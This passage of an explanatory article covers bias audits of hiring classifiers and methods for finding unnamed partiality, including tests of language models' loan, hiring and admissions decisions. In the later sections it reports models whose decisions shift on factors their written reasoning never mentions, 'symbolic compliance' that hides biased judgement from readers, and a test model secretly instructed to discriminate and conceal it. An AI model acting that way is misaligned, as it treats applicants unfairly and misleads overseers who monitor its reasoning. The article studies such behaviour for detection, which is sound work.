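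US guidelines apply the rule to each position separately, so Bommasani and colleagues did the same. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if it failed the rule for that group and the gap was too large to attribute to chance. They tested only positions with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race.

| | Asian applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 |
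| Positions with adverse impact | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% |
| Further recommendations needed to match the highest group | 29,320 | 11,513 |

These counts are corrected for the false alarms that testing so many positions can produce. Without the correction, 75 positions would have shown adverse impact on Asian applicants and 136 on Black applicants.

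Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, illustrates the effect of pooling with the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. Such reversals seem to have been rare in the actual data, since only 4 of the 877 positions tested had adverse impact on white applicants. More likely, the many positions with small gaps diluted the large gaps in others. Pooling by occupation still hid nearly all the adverse impact. The ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

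Combining race with sex made the figures worse. Of the applications from Black women, 43.8% went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, and the figure for Black men was 35.4%. The method may account for part of the increase, because it now compares each group with the highest of a larger number of groups.

### Limits of the study, and the vendor's position

The study shows large differences in recommendations, but it can't show whether the jobs justified them, because Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the classifiers predicted success at work. They also couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory classifier would have served the employers equally well. The results would be enough to begin an investigation under US law, but they don't prove that any employer broke the law.

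About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so the researchers had to leave out many positions and many affected people, and they expect their counts to be too low. That seems likely, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who state their race differ from those who don't. The study also covers only one vendor, which uses an unusual kind of test, and employers used the vendor's recommendations in different ways.

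The company says it tries to remove adverse impact from every classifier before use. A study it funded examined seven of them and confirmed that their training included a constraint against adverse impact. The later gaps may have arisen because applicants for a given job differed from the people on whom the company had checked the classifier, but the data don't settle this.

When Harver bought pymetrics in 2022, it described the company as "the leader in unbiased soft skills assessments". This claim predated the study and was not a response to its findings. Pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that let it review the paper for confidential information, without a veto, and have any corrective steps described there. The paper describes no such steps and includes no reply from the company.

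The choice between pooled and separate figures also matters for regulation. A law New York City passed in 2021 provides for bias audits of hiring algorithms. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's guidance appears to tell auditors to pool data from different positions and even different employers. An auditor who followed that guidance could examine every pymetrics recommendation and report no problem.

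### Rejected everywhere, for no named reason

The same data contain people whom the classifiers repeatedly turned down and who may have no recorded attribute in common. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and among those who applied to ten, 4% got none. Both figures are higher than they would be if the decisions for different positions had been independent, with the same rejection rates. Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment in which other researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, assuming independent decisions gave a quite accurate prediction of the share of applicants rejected everywhere.

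The likely reason is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, and twelve of the games are the same for every position. If many classifiers give similar weights to the same habits of play, they will reject the same people. The researchers had the company run 495 of its classifiers on 939 past applicants, and at least 52 recommended each applicant. But when the researchers drew positions at random from those that similar applicants had tried, each person needed 25 applications before fewer than one in a thousand was rejected everywhere. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

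The data can't rule out that some of these people were poor candidates. Others may share a trait that affects how they play but has little to do with the job, such as a slight tremor that slows their clicks (a hypothetical example that the study did not test). An audit by race and sex could miss them if the trait were equally common in every group compared.

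## Methods that search for unnamed partiality

An audit compares groups that somebody has defined. Several methods partly automate this step by using a computer to propose groups or attributes. They differ mainly in what the computer searches, and none can find partiality outside that search.

### Directions in an image generator

An image generator is a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Earlier researchers had found that moving the list in one direction can change a single attribute, such as the age of a face, but they needed labelled pictures to find each direction. Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, look for a direction without labels, by finding one that strongly changes a classifier's output:

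1. Start from a random list of numbers and move it along a trial direction w in several steps.
2. Generate a picture at each step and run the classifier on it.
3. Average the size of the changes in the classifier's output from each picture to the next. The loss is minus the logarithm of this average.
4. Use gradient descent to adjust w so that the loss falls, leaving the generator and the classifier as they are.

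Suppose a gender classifier gives four successive faces along one direction probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 of being female. The average change between successive faces is 0.23, and the loss is 1.46. Along another direction, the probabilities are 0.60, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.62, and the loss is 4.32, so descent favours the first direction.

Without a further constraint, the search would find the direction that turns women into men. Li and Xu therefore penalise any overlap between w and the direction for gender, and the user can exclude other known attributes in the same way. A person then looks at the row of pictures and names what changes, which requires recognising the attribute but not suspecting it beforehand. If the faces get older from left to right, for example, the classifier's answer depends on age.

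Li and Xu report that the method found the biased attribute in artificial datasets and in face classifiers, and less noticeable biased attributes in classifiers of objects and scenes. But a generator can produce only the kinds of variation it has learned. If the older women in its training pictures mostly had short hair, one direction may change both age and hair length, and the viewer can't tell which of them affects the classifier.

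### A second network that divides the images

A year later, Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, criticised such searches for relying on poor-quality generated images. Their system, DebiAN, uses real images. It trains a second network, the discoverer, to divide the images of one class, such as women, into two groups so that the classifier's average confidence in the right answer differs as much as possible between them.

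Suppose the classifier gives four women probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50 of being women. If we group the first two together and the last two together, the averages are 0.925 and 0.55, a gap of 0.375. If the first two have long hair and the last two have short hair, the grouping suggests that the classifier does worse on women with short hair.

Separating high scores from low ones always gives the largest gap, whatever the people look like. The grouping is informative only because the discoverer has to predict it from the image, which is easier if the people in a group share a visible trait.

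DebiAN then trains the classifier again, giving images from the worse-off group up to twice the weight, and the two networks continue to take turns. Li and colleagues report that this reduced known biases more than earlier methods that also worked without labels for the biased attribute. The discoverer also revealed that a gender classifier depended on how much hair was visible. The discoverer groups images without naming what they share, so a person still has to work that out, perhaps using heat maps, which have their own weaknesses.

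DebiAN is also poorly suited to small groups. The discoverer could get a large but meaningless gap by putting everyone in one group, because the average of an empty group counts as zero. Li and colleagues prevent this by penalising unequal groups. If q is the share of images in one of the groups, the discoverer's loss is

−ln(gap) − ln(1 − |2q − 1|)

Suppose the classifier is always wrong, with full confidence, about one woman in a thousand and always right about the rest. Separating those women from the rest gives a gap of 1 and a loss of 6.2. An even split with a gap of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, so minimizing the loss would favor the even split. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can make the right grouping harder to find, though it helped overall in their tests.

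### Clusters of errors

Slice discovery looks for groups of similar examples on which a classifier makes unusually many mistakes. A common version clusters the examples of each class by their internal features and compares the clusters' error rates. If a classifier gets 8% of all photographs wrong but 40% of those in one cluster, someone looks at the photographs in that cluster and tries to describe what they have in common.

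This works only if the affected examples have similar internal features, which Li and colleagues consider a tenuous assumption. Applicants with hyphenated surnames, for instance, differ in income and debts as much as other applicants do, so they may be spread over all the lender's clusters.

Clusters are also hard to describe. *Domino* (Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2022) uses features from networks that link images to text, so that a computer can suggest a description in words. In 1,235 tests with a known slice, it identified the slice 36% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than earlier methods.

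### Multicalibration

Developers can also correct a predictor without describing the group. A predictor is calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed rates, so that 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk of default do default. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018, requires this to hold approximately within every group in a large collection. The collection can include any group that a chosen kind of function can pick out from the input features, so nobody has to list protected attributes.

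An auditing algorithm looks for a group whose predictions are off, the predictor shifts its predictions for that group, and the search starts again. Suppose the lender's predictor gives a 10% risk to some applicants who are self-employed and new to their trade, but 30% of them default. If they make up 5% of all applicants, raising their predictions to 30% lowers the average squared error by

0.05 × (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.002

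The average squared error of a probability is between 0 and 1, so the lender can make at most 500 corrections of this size before the process ends.

When the process ends, the only guarantee is that the algorithm found no further group, and finding one is as hard as the learning problem behind subgroup audits. Small groups are again a problem, because correcting the predictions for them barely changes the average error. The method also uses the recorded labels as the truth, so it will reproduce any partiality in them.

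### Concepts proposed by a language model

Slice discovery and multicalibration need examples with known right answers, which an employer may not have when it asks a language model whom to interview. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, avoid this requirement by testing whether a change to an application changes the decision. Their search also starts from descriptions in words, so a tester doesn't have to interpret a direction or a cluster afterwards:

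1. Sort the applications into ten clusters and take three from each. A language model reads these 30 and proposes concepts that might affect a decision, such as the applicant's gender or tone.
2. For each concept, a language model writes two versions of an application, one with the concept and one without it or with its opposite. Another model discards concepts whose edits change too much else, which removed 42% of the candidates.
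3. Run the model under test on both versions and record its decisions and written reasoning.
4. Test whether the decisions flip more often in one direction than in the other.
5. Drop the concept if the written reasoning discusses it as a factor in more than 30% of the flipped cases. (An earlier check drops concepts that the model already discusses this often in the original applications.)

The researchers included the last step because they wanted influences that someone reading the model's reasoning would miss. They use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, justified or not, so a concept that passes all the steps is only a candidate for partiality.

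The statistical test is McNemar's, which ignores every pair with two identical decisions. Suppose a model decides 1,500 pairs of loan applications. It approves 60 applicants only in the formal version of their application and 30 only in the casual version. If tone made no difference, flips in the two directions would be equally likely. The test computes

χ² = (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10

Chance would produce a value this high with probability p ≈ 0.0016, which would be convincing if tone were the only concept tested. But testing 50 concepts at the usual 5% level would produce two or three false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of concepts, which lowers the threshold to 0.001, so the result for tone is not significant.

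If one flip had gone the other way, the result would have changed, since a split of 61 to 29 gives p ≈ 0.0007. With twice as many applications and the same proportions, 120 flips to 60, p would be about 0.000008. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that tone has no effect.

The method tests concepts in stages, which saves about a third of the runs. It accepts a concept early only on very strong evidence (in this example, p below about 0.000003 after half the applications) and drops concepts that are unlikely to reach the threshold.

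### Results for seven models

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loans and university admissions, using 766 to 2,500 pairs per concept. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured applicants whose applications suggested they were Black, by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points. Across all three tasks, every reported gender effect favoured women and every reported effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority. Claude Sonnet 4 also approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

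The search also found effects that an audit by race and sex would have missed:

| Attribute | Task | Model | Change in approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish language skills | Hiring | QwQ-32B | +4.0 points |
| Good English | Loans | Gemma 3 27B | +4.8 points |
| Good English | Loans | Gemma 3 12B | +3.5 points |
| Good English | Loans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | +2.1 points |
| Formal wording | Loans | Gemma 3 27B | +4.4 points |
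| Formal wording | Loans | Gemma 3 12B | +3.3 points |

In one pair of loan applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude treated the income in its reasoning as a sign of possible fraud and rejected the application. When it described him as African American, Claude called the income strong and approved it. Neither explanation looks suspicious on its own.

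Some of the edits changed more than they were meant to. In a pair that was supposed to differ only in tone, the casual applicant wanted a loan to "take a nice vacation", while the formal one wanted to take his family on a much-needed vacation. Gemma 3 27B rejected the first and approved the second, but the mention of his family might have caused the different outcome. The edit for Spanish also added experience in translating documents. A follow-up test suggested that the effect of Spanish is partly ethnic or cultural, not just a result of knowing more than one language.

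The sizes of the effects are less certain than their existence. All 52 effects passed the stricter test, but only 35 have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. This is probably because the intervals treat the two versions as if they came from unrelated applicants, which loses the precision gained by pairing. Arcuschin and colleagues call the effect sizes lower bounds because their strict thresholds remove borderline cases. Strict thresholds are a good reason to think they missed some effects, but the estimated size of an effect that barely passes is more likely to be too large than too small.

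Other studies found a gender effect in the same direction. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models* describes experiments in which models rated women and people of colour more favourably than white men with the same résumés and interview transcripts. In a Manhattan Institute report, *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) had models choose between two candidates. Most models chose women slightly more often for promotions, university places and loans, but any effect of ethnicity was very small.

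### The Yale study of startup pitches

In October 2026 the Russian technology site iXBT reported on Yale research under the headline *Ученые из Йельского университета поймали ИИ на скрытой дискриминации* ("Yale scientists catch AI in hidden discrimination"). The article described models that produce neutral text even though demographic cues have already distorted their internal evaluations. It appears to be based on *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out* by Botelho and colleagues, whose findings are more mixed.

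In one study, GPT evaluated identical startup pitches in which only the founder's name changed. Across 26,000 evaluations, it didn't systematically give lower scores to founders from underrepresented minorities. It ranked them last less often, but they were no more likely to win. If only the winner gets funding, avoiding last place doesn't help a founder. A tester could therefore find an effect or none, depending on whether she compared last places or wins.

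In a second set of experiments, GPT evaluated a pitch alongside an opinion written to imitate a biased human. It corrected for the opinion more readily when the bias was explicitly about the founder's identity than when it was phrased as neutral business criticism. Even in the explicit case, the corrections were limited. Botelho and colleagues propose the term "symbolic compliance" for suppressing open discrimination without changing much about how the model evaluates people.

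The second finding is more worrying for anyone who monitors decisions by reading them, since a biased judgement can pass as a comment about market size. However, both sets of experiments compare only outputs, so they can't establish iXBT's claim about what happens inside a model. The first set also gives little support to the headline, because it showed no systematic penalty for minority founders.

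### What a clean result shows

A search that finds nothing may still have missed effects that were too small to detect at its sample size, or that involved attributes or outcomes it didn't cover. With 1,600 pairs, a significance threshold of 0.001 and decisions that flip in one pair in five, the method of Arcuschin and colleagues has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 4.6 percentage points. The average effect it detected was 3.4 points, so it could easily have missed others of that size. When they ran the loan test on Gemma 3 12B five times, the effect of gender appeared every time, those of English and formal tone four times, and that of minority ethnicity twice.

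The method also drops concepts that the model's reasoning mentions often. In admissions, it found no unverbalised bias in Grok 4.1 Fast, but it had dropped 87% of the concepts for this reason. Even dismissing an attribute as "not a factor" counts as a mention, so the method would miss gender bias in a model that routinely wrote that gender was irrelevant and then favoured women. A lender that wants to find all partiality, hidden or not, would need to test each concept's effect on decisions before applying this filter.

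To check that the method works, the team secretly instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or reject loan applicants because of a given concept and to keep this out of its reasoning. The method detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases and got the direction right each time. This is good evidence that the testing steps work, but the 20 concepts came from the method's own earlier proposals, so the check doesn't measure how often a language model would propose the right concept.

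That step limits what the search can find. The language model is prompted to suggest what a biased or dishonest person might respond to and is directed to protected attributes, so it unsurprisingly proposed gender and race. If one applicant in a thousand has a hyphenated surname, 30 randomly chosen applications have a 3% chance of including one. The model might still propose hyphens. A person can also add concepts by hand, but that requires someone to name the attribute.

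The proposed concept must also be something a language model can put into words and change in a text. The image patterns that let networks predict race from X-rays don't meet this condition, nor would a slight tremor that affects how someone plays a hiring game. An image generator might reproduce the X-ray patterns, but experts who can't see them in real scans may not recognise them in generated ones. Editing a model's internal features avoids rewriting the text, but it works only for attributes someone has already chosen.

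The result may not carry over to another setting. Most of the models in Rozado's study tended to prefer the candidate listed first in the prompt when the outcome was favourable. Arcuschin and colleagues' method couldn't find this preference in the tasks they used, because the models decided each application separately. They also adapted an earlier study's demographic categories to a decision task and found no significant effects in Gemma 2 9B, although the earlier study had found biases in debates and career advice.

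Even for a familiar attribute such as gender, the choice of categories affects which biases a test can find. *Beyond the Binary Gender Bias in LLM Evaluated Insurance Claims* (2026) tested six models on 1,388 vehicle claims, giving the claimant as male, female, non-binary or of unspecified gender. When the prompt included the claimant's name and a description of the accident, none of the models treated men and women significantly differently. Three did when the prompt left out some of that information, and nearly all the bias affected non-binary claimants and those of unspecified gender.

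Opposite effects can also cancel out, as they did for the classifier that accepted only Black men and white women. If fluent Spanish leads to interviews for 60 more women and 60 fewer men, McNemar's test shows no effect unless the tester thinks to split the Spanish results by sex.
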